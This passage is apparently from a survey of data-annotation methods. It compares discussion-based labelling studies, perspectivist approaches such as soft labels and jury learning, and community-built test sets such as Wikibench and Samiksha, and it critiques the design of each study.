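Drapeau and colleagues tested the effect on individuals by comparing 51 annotators who only assessed items with 116 who also justified their answers and then reconsidered them after reading a counter-argument. Accuracy was 59% in the first group and 71% in the second. The second group's initial answers were already 66% correct, so more than half of the difference appeared before anyone had read a counter-argument. Writing a reason may have made these annotators more careful, although the researchers could not rule out that the longer task had kept a different kind of worker. Reading another person's argument then added about five percentage points. These arguments came from the most accurate annotators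 in an earlier run, so a project without an answer key would find it harder to choose such arguments.

The team also wrote more expert arguments for five sentences. Annotators changed their answers 46% of the time in response to these, compared with 20% for arguments by other annotators. But the share of changes that led to the correct answer was about the same for both.

An early prototype had a more serious problem of this kind. Bad arguments moved almost as many people away from the correct answer as good arguments moved towards it. The researchers responded by selecting annotators whose own written reasons scored as complex on a standard readability formula. In this group, accuracy rose from 63% before reading a counter-argument to 78% afterwards. However, they selected the group after collecting the data, and a later team that tried the same filter found it had little effect.

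In simulations with equal budgets, the full system with selected annotators reached 84%, compared with 58% for a majority vote. The votes settled after three or four people, and paying for more did not help. Advocates of discussion describe this same failure.

The 20 test sentences were among those earlier annotators had found hardest, and the correct answer to every one was "true". Anything that made people more likely to answer "true" would therefore have looked like better judgement. A fairer test would have included equally difficult sentences where the answer was "false".

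### Cicero: live argument between people who disagree

A stored argument cannot be adapted to a reader's particular mistake. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) replaced it with live conversation. Annotators first answered every item alone. The system then paired two people who disagreed on an item and opened a chat window showing both answers. Either person could end the chat by reporting that they had reached agreement or could not. The same two people never discussed the same item twice, but each could later meet a new partner who held a different view, so a correct answer could spread from one conversation to the next. One participant told a partner that "someone else" had earlier defended an answer that had "made sense to me".

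The team rewrote the guidelines for the "lived in" task as five rules with short names, so that people could cite them while typing. An annotator could write, for example, that Louisiana isn't a country and "therefore NonCountry applies". Participants used the names in 70% of the discussions, but those discussions were no more likely than the others to end in agreement.

Before starting, annotators had to pass a quiz on the rules and complete an exercise in recognising good arguments. In earlier trials with little training, many discussions failed because one or both people did not understand the task. The main experiment on this task also excluded anyone who missed any of three simple check questions. Its results therefore apply to trained and screened annotators, and an unscreened crowd might do worse.

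On 23 difficult sentences, including the 20 from MicroTalk, live discussion raised the average annotator's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for a reconstruction of MicroTalk's one-shot exchange. The difference is statistically significant, but only 38 people took part in the live discussions and 12 in the one-shot exchange. The live group also spent much longer on disputed items, and this extra thinking time may explain some of its advantage. Its members had an average of 7.7 discussions of nearly four minutes each, or about half an hour in total, while the others read an average of 16.8 counter-arguments for about 14 seconds each, or about four minutes. The near-absence of "false" items also affects this comparison.

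The second experiment used a word game based on *Codenames*, in which players look for the one candidate word that is related to a positive clue but to none of the negative clues. In a practice question, the candidates were "business", "card" and "knot", the positive clues were "suit" and "tie", and the negative clues included "corporation" and "speed". The answer is "card", because "business" is related to "corporation" and "knot" to "speed". The real questions had about seven to ten candidates. A written argument prepared in advance would have to rebut all the alternatives, but in a live chat each player needs to answer only the partner's choice.

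Individual accuracy rose from 66.7% before discussion (56 of 84 answers) to 98.8% afterwards (83 of 84), with 12 players each answering seven questions. The researchers had written each question to have a single best answer, and had checked with expert testers that a convincing argument existed against every wrong option. These conditions were ideal for discussion to lead players to the right answer. Two thirds of the first answers were already correct, so a vote might have solved many of the questions without discussion.

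Judging from the transcripts, people seem to have changed their answers mostly because of their partners' arguments. The researchers classified the reasons for these changes. On the "lived in" task, they attributed 79% of the changes to a partner's argument and 18% to a better understanding of the rules. In the word game, they attributed 55% to arguments and 28% to agreement about what a word meant.

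Chen, Bragg and colleagues would reserve live argument for high-stakes decisions and the hardest tasks, such as labelling challenging test sets. They do not recommend it for ordinary training data, where buying more labels, even imperfect ones, may be a better use of money.

### Two minutes with a partner

Cicero brought together only people who disagreed. *Working in Pairs* (Ho and Yin, 2018) tested a simpler arrangement based on peer instruction, a teaching method in which students answer a question alone, discuss it with a neighbour and answer again. Two annotators each answered independently, saw the other's answer, chatted freely for two minutes and then submitted a final answer. The study did not select pairs for disagreement or train annotators in how to argue.

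The experiment covered three common types of paid online work. In one, 388 people used a table of distinguishing features to decide whether a photographed dog was a Siberian husky or a malamute. In another, 382 people copied number plates from photographs, and in the third, 250 people transcribed five-second recordings of speech. Everyone did six items, two with a partner and four alone. One version of the experiment put the shared items first and the other put them last. Nobody knew the order in advance, so people who disliked chatting could not choose the other version. Ho and Yin then compared the first two items, which people did with a partner in one version and alone in the other.

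Discussion reduced errors on all three tasks. For the dog photographs, a majority vote of the final labels was wrong on about 10% of images, compared with about 20% when people worked alone. In the chats, people defended their answers but also shared what they had noticed. One pair worked out a recording after one of them realised that the speaker pronounced "was" with a "v".

Knowing that a partner was waiting had a small effect of its own. People spent 21 seconds on a dog photograph before the discussion, compared with 16 seconds when they expected to work alone. But their first answers were significantly better only on the transcription task, so extra effort explains little of the gain. As in the other systems, people who worked alone did not get a second attempt, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from looking again.

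The benefit did not carry over to later items. People who had just discussed two items did no better on the next two, which they labelled alone, than people who had discussed nothing. To test whether the later items were too different from the earlier ones, Ho and Yin ran follow-up experiments in which annotators chose which of two meals contained more of some nutrient. Even when the later items involved the same principle, discussion alone did not help. A pair might work out that peanut butter has more protein than a banana and then be unsure how it compares with cream cheese.

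Later solo answers improved only when the items shared a principle and an expert's explanation followed the discussion. In a final experiment, all 494 participants received the expert's explanation. The error rate on later items was 27.3% for those who had also discussed the earlier ones and 22.7% for those who had not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The improvement evidently came from the explanation rather than the discussion. Cicero's team also tested for learning and found no significant effect. These sessions were short, and months of shared work might have a different result, but teams should not expect a few early conversations to improve the labels people later give alone.

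In a follow-up paper, *Leveraging peer communication to enhance crowdsourcing*, Tang, Ho and Yin (2019) again found that discussion improved work on three types of task. They also accepted the main argument for keeping annotators apart, that discussion makes their answers more correlated, and that it costs more. They therefore designed a procedure that decides, as the labels come in, whether another discussion is worth paying for.

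### Revolt: disagreement as a sign of an unclear concept

In all the experiments above, a disagreement meant that somebody was wrong. Annotators may also disagree because nobody has told them exactly what a concept covers. Suppose a project wants photographs of cats, and the collection includes lions, cartoon cats and cat-shaped cushions. Two careful people can label a cushion differently, and no further evidence about it will show which of them is right.

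Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) designed a workflow called *Revolt* for this problem. Annotators first vote on each item without detailed guidelines. Where they disagree, they explain their votes, read each other's explanations, and sort the disputed items into categories, such as "cartoon" or "big cat" in the example above. The project's owner then decides which categories should count. If the owner later wants to include lions, they can relabel the whole category at once without collecting new labels.

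The collaborative workflow produced high-quality labels without guidelines, but it initially cost more than ordinary crowdsourced labelling. Chang and colleagues also compared it with a version in which annotators did not collaborate, and found the collaborative version more accurate and cheaper. Its accuracy still depends on what the owner wants the label to mean, which the annotators could not have known when they voted. Collaboration helped the owner here see which decisions the original instructions had left open.

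Projects still have annotators discuss their work partway through labelling. For *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), graduate students in political science labelled passages in contributions to a French public consultation as statements, premises or solutions. After a third of the work, four of the five annotators met to discuss their difficulties and some of the contributions that two people had labelled very differently. Median accuracy then rose from 0.63 to 0.77, but mean accuracy rose only from 0.64 to 0.66, so the improvement was uneven. There was no comparison group that continued without a meeting, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

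*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) used several rounds of discussion and adjudication to settle disagreements, and revised its guidelines as a result. In one round, a new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of the items, while two experienced annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer's agreement with each of them was barely better than chance. If the newcomer has misunderstood a rule, discussion can correct the mistake, and a clearer guideline will then help later recruits too. But if the newcomer understands the rules and regards more of the remarks as stigmatising, the other two have no way to prove that judgement wrong.

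## The case for recording disagreement

Discussion can produce a single label even when neither side can prove the other wrong. Perspectivism is the view that some items have several valid labels and that datasets should keep them. Perspectivists accept that annotators make mistakes, but argue that people who fully understand the instructions can still disagree about whether a comment is toxic, a review is sarcastic or an answer is safe, because their experiences and values differ. A single label then records the view of only some annotators, and users of the dataset cannot tell which ones.

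Fleisig and colleagues point out that projects often confuse two meanings of "bias". An annotator whose labels lie far from the group's average is statistically biased, but not necessarily prejudiced. If a remark targets the annotator's own community, that annotator may know more about it than the others do, and the average may be the prejudiced judgement.

Perspectivists need evidence that such differences are more than careless reading. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, cites earlier research in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings, and noise alone could not explain it. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts that some annotators labelled "hate speech" and others merely "offensive". The annotators had also highlighted the words that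 influenced them. In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, at least half of the words that either person highlighted were highlighted by both. Pairs who disagreed overlapped about as much as pairs who agreed. Most pairs who disagreed had apparently noticed the same evidence but set different thresholds for hate speech, although two people can highlight the same word and understand it differently.

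Some of the differences follow group membership. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected labels for 6,822 posts about eight groups, such as Muslims and women. Three annotators from the targeted group and three from outside it labelled each post. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders called posts toxic more often overall, but on posts about Asian people they more often missed harm that Asian annotators saw. Existing moderation tools matched the targeted groups' verdicts only 63.6% of the time on average. A language model had written the original posts, so the figures may differ for posts written by people. Suvarna and colleagues treat the targeted group's verdict as correct, so each post still has a single label, but readers know whose view it represents.

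### Soft labels

The simplest way to keep disagreement is a soft label, which stores the share of annotators who gave each answer. Suppose six out of ten annotators call a comment toxic and four do not. A majority vote stores "toxic", while a soft label stores 0.6 and 0.4. One way to score a model against a soft label is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the model's shares and the annotators'. Lower is better:

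| Model | Estimated chance of "toxic" | Scored against the majority label | Distance from the soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | right | 0.70 |
| B | 60% | right | 0 |
| C | 45% | wrong | 0.30 |

Scoring against the majority label cannot separate A from B, and it ranks A above C even though C's estimate is much closer to what the annotators thought. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) found the same problem in real data on the severity of cyberbullying, where models with equal accuracy on majority labels differed greatly in how well they matched the distribution of annotators' labels. On a dataset with details about the annotators, a model that reported the distribution matched both men's and women's judgements better than one trained on majority labels, but the gap between its fit to men and its fit to women stayed the same.

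Competitions have started to score systems this way. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes the third edition of Learning with Disagreements, which dropped majority-label scoring. In one task, systems predicted the distribution of labels. In the other, they predicted how a particular annotator would label an item, given examples of that person's earlier labels. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) explains that, for ratings on a scale, the organisers used the Wasserstein distance, which also measures how far off a prediction is. If everyone said 5, predicting 4 gives an error of 1, while predicting −5 gives an error of 10.

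Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, showed that language models could predict individual annotators' labels well from such examples, and that combining these predictions produced competitive soft labels. *STABLEVAL* (2026), however, cites studies in which language models often failed to reproduce human disagreement, especially on tasks that required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

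*STABLEVAL* also notes that few methods aim to keep the ranking of systems stable when the annotators change. This matters most for contested items. If 60% of a population would call a comment toxic, five people drawn at random will produce a majority for "not toxic" 31.7% of the time. A soft label, which records the share of annotators who chose each answer, changes less abruptly but is still imprecise. With ten annotators, its standard error is about 15 percentage points.

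### Jury learning

A soft label can show that four in ten annotators disagreed, but not who they were. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes that whoever builds a classifier should state whose judgements it follows. Its system learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment, using the text, the person's earlier ratings and details such as gender, race and politics. The builder then specifies the make-up of a jury, typically of twelve people. The system draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each without simulating any discussion, and returns the median jury's result.

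Suppose the comment with the 6-to-4 split uses a word that the group it describes has reclaimed. Four of the ten annotators belong to that group, and one of them calls the comment toxic, as do five of the six outsiders. A twelve-person jury with six members from each side would on average cast 6.5 votes for "toxic", a majority. With eight group members and four outsiders, the same labels would give an average of 5.3 votes, which is too few for a majority, so the verdict changes.

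Gordon and colleagues trained the system on 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. A conventional model's predictions differed from individual annotators' ratings by 0.90 points on average. Adding information about the groups annotators belonged to reduced the error to 0.81, and also adding information about which individual gave each rating reduced it to 0.61. Less than a third of the improvement came from group membership, so a jury with a suitable demographic mix only roughly reflects the views of the people it represents.

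The researchers also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could use 16 of the designs. The share of non-white jurors in these designs was nearly three times the share among the dataset's annotators, and using these juries changed 14% of the classifier's verdicts. No outside standard can show whether the new verdicts were better, but the result suggests that those verdicts had depended on a mix of annotators that nobody had deliberately chosen.

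### Live deliberation on sarcasm and on facts

A project can check whether discussion would settle a disagreement before recording it as permanent. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had 316 Mechanical Turk workers discuss two kinds of text. For a sarcasm task, they chose 40 short Amazon reviews on which five earlier annotators had split three to two. For a relation task, about whether someone had lived or died in a certain place, they used 40 sentences from the MicroTalk research. Official guidelines gave a correct answer for 25 of these sentences.

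The paid work had four stages, which started an hour apart and took about 15 minutes each. Annotators first labelled ten texts alone and highlighted their evidence. The system then put them in groups of three, with one dissenter on each disputed text, for two rounds of live chat. After the second round, each person privately chose one of the two labels or a third option, "irresolvable". In the last stage, they saw each other's final answers and explained the outcome. About 22% of participants dropped out before the end.

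Schaekermann and colleagues counted a disagreement as resolved only if everyone in the group agreed on one of the two labels. They do not report the overall share of disagreements resolved. The closest figure they give covers 136 groups that started two against one, which were about as likely to settle on the initial majority's answer as not. The researchers conclude that their design discouraged people from blindly following the majority. However, the groups that did not settle on the majority's answer include both those that adopted the dissenter's answer and those that never agreed, so this is weak evidence against conformity.

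Several things predicted whether a group would resolve its disagreement:

- **The reason for it.** Groups were less successful when members blamed personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence in the text. The odds of success were almost 90% lower if all members called the case subjective than if none did.
- **The starting split.** Groups that began two against one had about half the odds of success of pairs, which formed when a third member dropped out.
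- **The balance of the chat.** Groups whose members all wrote similar amounts resolved fewer disagreements than groups where one person wrote much more than another.

The analysis found no reliable difference between sarcasm and relation disputes after accounting for these factors. This result counts against treating a whole task as either subjective or factual, because both tasks contained disagreements that people could settle and others they could not. But members gave their reasons after the discussion, and some may have called a case subjective because they had just failed to agree on it.

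The study also included a comparison that Cicero and *Working in Pairs* lacked. Another 24 people reconsidered their answers alone, and 26 did so after seeing how others had voted. Neither group's revised answers were detectably better than people's first answers. People who discussed the relation sentences had significantly higher F1 scores than both groups, although the paper shows the scores only in a chart. This suggests discussion itself improved the answers. But the scoring left out answers that people had changed to "irresolvable", so part of the gain could have come from removing the hardest cases.

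### Unclear items and divided annotators

A 6-to-4 split among ten annotators can arise because all of them were unsure, or because six were sure of one answer and four of the other. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) separated these cases by asking annotators for a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single one. An item's ambiguity is the average width of the ranges. Its disagreement score is the overlap expected by chance for ranges of that width, minus the actual overlap.

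If two annotators both answer 0.2 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, ambiguity is high, at 0.6, but the disagreement score is −0.4, because the ranges overlap completely, whereas chance would give an overlap of 0.6. If one answers 0.1 to 0.2 and the other 0.8 to 0.9, ambiguity is only 0.1, but the disagreement score rises to 0.1 because the ranges do not overlap.

Ambiguity and disagreement call for different remedies. For ambiguity, Chen and Zhang added context, such as the comment that a disputed comment was replying to. For disagreement, they had groups of two or three people discuss an item and write a general guideline for similar cases. Annotators who had not taken part in the discussions then rated the items with five or six of these guidelines in their instructions. The tasks were to rate the similarity of 50 pairs of words and the toxicity of 50 Wikipedia comments.

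| Task | Fall in ambiguity with context | Fall in disagreement with guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Word similarity | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Toxicity | 25.7% | 11.2% |

These figures cover only five items from each set, the most ambiguous or most disputed tenth. Items picked for an extreme score also tend to score less extremely the next time. This tendency is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the remedy meant for the other problem produced no significant fall.

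Neither remedy worked as well when applied to every item. Adding context raised average disagreement by 2.1% on word similarity and 3.5% on toxicity, though neither rise met the researchers' threshold for significance. Guidelines had no reliable effect on the full sets, and they made the most disputed word pairs more ambiguous, perhaps because they gave annotators more to consider. Choosing a remedy for each item lowered the averages for both problems, but not significantly.

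Perspectivists could accept these results and still question what the guidelines achieved. One guideline read, "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic." Annotators who follow it will agree more often because two or three people have decided a question of values for them. According to the discussion instructions, there was no single correct answer, and two opposite rules for a practice task were equally valid. The fall in disagreement therefore shows that the labels became more consistent, but not that they became more accurate. A written rule does at least let later users see which view was adopted.

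### What happens when projects discard contested items

Many projects, including X-Value, AgentCollabBench and DramaGrow, leave some contested items out of the score. This makes the remaining labels more dependable but changes what the test measures.

Take a test with 700 clear items and 300 contested ones, and count a model as right when it matches the majority:

| Model | Clear items | Contested items | Whole test | After discarding |
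|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 65% | 86.0% | 95% |
| B | 92% | 80% | 88.4% | 92% |

Discarding the contested items adds nine points to A's score and puts it ahead of B. A team that chose A on this basis would get the model that does worse on the comments most likely to cause complaints.

The discarded share can be large. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), 85% of comments drew some form of disagreement. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each conversation turn, and all five agreed on only about 25% of turns. A language model acting as judge also did worse where people agreed less. On a two-category version of the labels, it scored 80% where three or four annotators had agreed and 75.5% where only two had.

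Discarding items that annotators disagree on can also remove one kind of item more than another. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) cite a dataset of 24,000 tweets. A majority of annotators labelled 5% of them as hate speech, but all of the annotators did so for only 1.3%. Requiring unanimity would therefore discard about three quarters of the tweets that the majority labelled as hate speech. The researchers object that such filtering hides opinions that a system's users still hold, and that the system will encounter such items in use anyway.

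Keeping the items but scoring them by majority label also hides the problem. Gordon and colleagues tested a toxicity model with ROC AUC, which measures how reliably a model scores toxic comments above non-toxic ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.973 against majority labels and 0.726 against estimates of what individual annotators thought. A system that always gave the majority's verdict would have scored only 0.734 against those estimates, so most of the drop reflects disagreement among the annotators. A single label loses little on tasks where people mostly agree, such as identifying which meaning of a word a sentence uses, where a system that always gave the majority's verdict scored 99.7% for accuracy.

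### Misreadings and single decisions

Those who favour consensus reply that some of this disagreement is only error. When annotators in the toxicity data rated the same comment twice, they contradicted themselves 29% of the time on comments that about 60% of annotators called toxic. If each label has a chance *f* of differing from the person's usual answer, two labels will conflict with probability 2*f*(1 − *f*), so *f* is about 0.18. Correcting for errors at that rate turns a 60–40 split into about 65–35. Inconsistency therefore made opinion look more evenly divided than it was, but about a third of annotators still disagreed with the majority.

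This correction cannot detect a mistake that someone makes every time, such as the misreading of "K-12", because a consistent mistake looks like a stable opinion. Fleisig and colleagues accept that perspectivist projects need ways to remove careless work without removing dissent. They mention the option of including control items so clear that no reasonable person would disagree about them.

The other reply is that a deployed system must act on one answer. A website either removes a comment or leaves it up, so a model that predicts a 6-to-4 split perfectly will still displease at least four people in ten. Training on the disagreement does not solve this problem. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, neither soft labels nor separate predictions for each annotator restored accuracy for posts on the border between hateful and offensive. The only improvement was that one model became suitably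 uncertain about these posts.

Perspectivists can reply that a system can act on a single label even if the dataset stores several. A children's forum might remove any comment that 30% of people find toxic, while a debating forum might wait for 70%. If the dataset recorded the 6-to-4 split, the first forum would remove the comment and the second would keep it, whereas both would remove it if the dataset recorded only "toxic". Somebody still has to choose the threshold, but recording the split lets each forum choose and defend its own.

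### Labels from before and after discussion

A project can also let annotators discuss an item without losing their first answers. The public dataset from Schaekermann and colleagues contains the original and revised labels, the highlighted evidence and the conversations. Wikibench, a system for Wikipedia editors, stores individual labels alongside a consensus label. The original labels are worth keeping because, as Gordon and colleagues write in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, aggressive efforts to settle disputes during labelling can hide real differences of opinion even in the raw data.

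Suppose ten annotators split 6 to 4 on an item, then all agree after one of them quotes a rule the others had missed. The split probably came from a misreading, and the final label can serve as the reference. If they are still split 6 to 4 after a careful discussion, a soft label describes the item better. If they all agree but nobody has offered an argument, the four may have given in, and the project can use the first answers instead. The labels alone would not distinguish the first outcome from the last, so a project also needs to record the reasons annotators give.

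Storing both sets of labels costs little after the discussion, but the discussion itself is expensive. Both sets also come only from the annotators the project recruited, who may differ from the people the system will affect.

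## The case for letting annotators and communities shape the test set

A project can recruit annotators from the people a system affects and still let outsiders choose the items and define the labels. Advocates of community evaluation want the affected people to make those decisions too, and to settle disputes. They argue that outsiders can label carefully, agree with each other and still measure the wrong thing.

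*Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which harmless phrases in African American English were labelled as toxic in crowdsourced datasets. Suppose a forum whose members write in this dialect tests a moderation tool on 1,000 of their harmless comments, using labels from outsiders. The tool wrongly flags 100 comments, but the outsiders also labelled 80 of those "toxic". The test therefore shows only 20 false alarms, and the members discover the other 80 once the tool is running. Hiring more annotators from the same pool would not help, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

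### How Wikibench works

Volunteers called patrollers check recent changes to Wikipedia, and AI models help by flagging the edits most likely to be harmful. Kuo and colleagues cite an estimate that reviewing all 290,000 daily edits by hand would take 483 hours a day, and that a model can cut this by 90%. The most widely used system, ORES, learned from labels that volunteers gave on a separate website, Wikilabels. Each edit went to one volunteer, who worked alone and saw only the edits they had labelled.

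Kuo and colleagues built Wikibench so that editors could create a test set together within Wikipedia. A patroller reviewing an edit can add it to the dataset by labelling it on the same page. One label records whether the edit damages the article, and another records whether the person who made the edit acted in good faith, since a well-meaning newcomer can also do damage. The patroller can also mark low confidence and leave a note. Nobody else can change the patroller's individual label.

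Each edit also has a primary label, meant to record the group's consensus. It starts as a copy of the first individual label. Any editor may then change it, and the system notifies earlier annotators of the change. Wikibench relies on discussion rather than majority vote to set the primary label, because Wikipedia's principle is that "polling is not a substitute for discussion". Patrollers whose labels conflict with the primary label see a message encouraging them to discuss it, and every edit has its own talk page. Editors can sort a public table of the whole dataset to find the most disputed edits.

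The individual labels preserve disagreement much as soft labels do, and the confidence marks help explain it. In one case, confident editors disagreed about a change to a link. Some called it damaging because it broke a style guideline, while others replied that it made the text easier to read and that the guideline was not strictly mandatory.

In a one-week trial, 12 editors of the English Wikipedia labelled 757 edits. The researchers offered each editor $150 to give at least ten labels and join at least three discussions a day for five days, and to attend an introductory session and an interview. The editors sometimes shared local knowledge. One editor saw nothing wrong with a photograph added to an article about a Southeast Asian coffee, until a participant from Singapore explained in a note that the company logo in it made it a copyright violation.

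The participants also changed the test. An argument about an edit that added links to an already overlinked article led them to ask what "damaging" meant. The researchers had defined a damaging edit only as one that causes damage. The editors wrote a longer definition, under which an edit that makes an article neither better nor worse counts as "not damaging". They later removed edits that administrators had hidden from public view, because they wanted anyone to be able to inspect the data. They also wrote a warning that the dataset was not a representative sample of Wikipedia's edits. Volunteers on Wikilabels could not have made any of these decisions.

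Only 57% of the edits received labels from two or more people. For the other 43%, the consensus label was one person's judgement. Among edits added to the dataset while all 12 participants were active, 79% received labels from two or more people.

### The check on 33 disputed edits

Kuo and colleagues tested whether Wikibench's labels reflected the community better than Wikilabels' did, using 90 edits that already had a Wikilabels label. The earlier annotator had been unsure about 30 of them. Another 30 had labels that conflicted with what had happened on Wikipedia; for example, an annotator had called an edit damaging but nobody had reverted it. The last 30 had neither problem. At least two trial participants labelled each edit without knowing that it had a special purpose, and the edits then went through the normal Wikibench process.

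Wikibench's primary labels differed from Wikilabels' on 33 of the 90 edits, 27 of them on damage and 18 on intent. Five other Wikipedians, who did not know the earlier labels, spent a week labelling these 33 edits and reaching a consensus through ordinary article and talk pages. Their consensus matched Wikibench's labels more often than Wikilabels'.

This does not show that discussion produced the better labels, because Wikibench used several annotators per edit and Wikilabels used only one. If every annotator is right 80% of the time and nobody discusses anything, the majority of three annotators is right in 68% of the cases where a fourth disagrees with it. Asking more people could therefore explain Wikibench's better labels by itself. A fairer comparison would have set its labels against a vote by the same number of annotators, each working alone.

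The five Wikipedians also reached their labels by discussion, and the researchers recruited them from people who had shown interest in the trial but were unavailable that week. If discussion among such editors favours certain answers, it would favour them in both groups. Still, on a question such as whether too many links damage an article, the labels should record what the community would decide, and two separate groups reaching the same decision is evidence of that.

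The two methods differ less often across the whole pool than in this sample, because two thirds of the 90 edits came from the unsure and contested groups, which made up only 24% of the pool. One person's label may usually be enough for ordinary edits.

### ORES, Revert-Risk and a reversed ranking

The Wikimedia Foundation developed Revert-Risk to replace ORES. It trained the new model on Wikipedia's history of reverts, treating a revert as a sign that an edit was bad. The developers write in the model's documentation that it predicts reverts better than ORES "in almost all scenarios." But when Kuo and colleagues compared the two models on Wikibench's damage labels, ORES did better, with an AUC of 0.84 to Revert-Risk's 0.79.

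AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen damaging edit a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. If a model scores two damaging edits at 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones at 0.6 and 0.1, it ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. Kuo and colleagues give no margin of error, but the standard error is about 0.015 for each model by a common approximation, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

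One edit shows how the ranking could reverse. An editor was removing vandalism, and the vandal kept undoing the repair. The participants and ORES both labelled the repair harmless, but Revert-Risk flagged it. Revert-Risk correctly predicted that someone would revert the repair, but a patroller who relied on its warning might have undone the repair too.

The reversal is good evidence that predicting reverts and detecting damage are different tasks. It is weaker evidence for collaborative labelling, because damage labels from people working alone might also have reversed the ranking. ORES had an advantage on this test because its developers had trained it on volunteers' labels for the same two questions. Up to 90 of Wikibench's 757 edits came from the Wikilabels collection that supplied those labels, so some may have been in ORES's training data. Patrollers had chosen to open many of the others,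 so the comparison might come out differently on a random sample. A developer who wants a tool for patrollers may still prefer to test it on the kind of edits that patrollers review.

### The bridging benchmark

Annotators can help shape a test without belonging to a community that will use the system. For *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) hired seven people through a US staffing agency to label 11,973 comments from news sites. The benchmark tests whether a model can recognise comments that help or hinder conversation across political divides. It covers six attributes: reasoning, curiosity, respect, compassion, alienation and moral outrage.

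The researchers wrote the first definitions from social science theory and tested them with crowdworkers. In three 90-minute training sessions, the hired annotators labelled examples, argued about where their labels differed and suggested changes to the definitions. The researchers finalized the wording after training, but the groups kept meeting weekly to discuss difficult comments. One participant recalled that annotators had to devise more specific definitions as the project went on. New annotators who had only the official wording might therefore label the comments differently.

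The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle more than two annotators. It compared the results with an older dataset of similar size, for which crowdworkers had followed a template and had no exchange with the people who set the task:

| Attribute | Older crowd labels | Bridging benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (listed as "constructive") | 0.314 | 0.435 |
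| Curiosity | 0.193 | 0.625 |
| Compassion (listed as "empathy") | 0.217 | 0.442 |
| Alienation | 0.309 | 0.544 |
| Moral outrage | 0.300 | 0.532 |
| Respect | no data | 0.489 |

Agreement was higher on all five attributes that appear in both datasets, by 0.248 on average. The comparison is between two separate datasets, and discussion was only one of several differences between them. The hired annotators had passed interviews, received training and worked on the task for ten weeks. The researchers had also used a model to select comments in which the attributes were more common, and chance-corrected agreement depends on how common they are. At the weekly meetings, annotators saw figures from their previous week's work, which may have encouraged them to label alike.

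The annotators were also alike in ways that could raise agreement. All seven lived in the Minneapolis–Saint Paul area and had university degrees. Six described themselves as liberal, and the seventh did not state a political view. One annotator wrote that it was "very difficult to remain unbiased" about far-right politics. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues acknowledge the lack of diversity, which is a serious limitation for a benchmark about political division because conservative annotators might have drawn the line between moral outrage and fair criticism differently.

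### Anti-autistic speech

Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, describes a project led by an autistic researcher in which four of the six annotators were neurodivergent. The annotators labelled sentences from Twitter and Reddit for hostility or prejudice towards autistic people. After each round, they discussed the disputed sentences and relabelled them together, and the researchers revised the labels in response.

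The first version asked whether a sentence was explicitly ableist, implicitly ableist or neither. The annotators asked for a category for unrelated sentences, and then for separate labels for general ableism and prejudice against autistic people. These finer distinctions caused new disputes. A slur for people with intellectual disabilities, for instance, is also used against autistic people. In a final design session, the annotators settled on two labels, "anti-autistic" and "not anti-autistic". The researchers had expected the distinction between explicit and implicit prejudice to matter, but the annotators preferred to drop it.

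Agreement rose from −0.3 in the first round, which is worse than chance, to 0.2 in the second. It changed little in the third and later reached a moderate level. Each round used new sentences. This kept annotators from repeating labels they had already discussed, but it also means the scores do not compare the same items before and after discussion. Rizvi reduced all the labels to two categories to make the rounds comparable. Even so, clearer instructions, practice and easier sentences could each have contributed to the rise.

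Discussion changed how annotators understood some items. One sentence used clinical language to describe autistic children's responses to fear as "atypical". The annotators first labelled it implicitly ableist, then changed the label to explicitly ableist after discussing how the word implies that non-autistic brains are the norm. The change fits the view that people can learn from each other what a phrase implies, though no outside standard can show that the later label was more accurate.

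The annotators also felt less confident about calling a sentence "not ableist" when they worked in a group, and tended to choose "unrelated" instead. They may have become more aware of possible harm, or been reluctant to defend a remark in front of others. The final two-label scheme hides this hesitation because it labels both unrelated sentences and those that need more context "not anti-autistic". Rizvi warns that such a scheme could miss prejudice that is only implied. The project was also too small to establish what autistic people in general would want, and Rizvi recommends asking them whether to keep the distinction between explicit and implicit speech.

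### Samiksha and Weval

Newer projects try to involve many more people. The Collective Intelligence Project argues in *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* that Western institutions produce evaluations "removed from the lived experience of the rest of the world". It worked with Microsoft Research India and Karya, a company that pays people across India for data work, to create Samiksha, a test of how well chatbots answer everyday questions about health, law, money and education.

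*Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, describes how the partners first interviewed 14 civil society organisations about the questions people ask and the answers they need. The interviews produced a list of topics and helped shape the scoring criteria. Paid native speakers then wrote 23,785 questions in 11 languages, drawing on their own lives. One health question, of a kind unlikely to appear in a medical exam, came from someone who could not speak freely to a gynaecologist because the doctor told the patient's mother everything. The person wanted to know how to change doctors without making things awkward.

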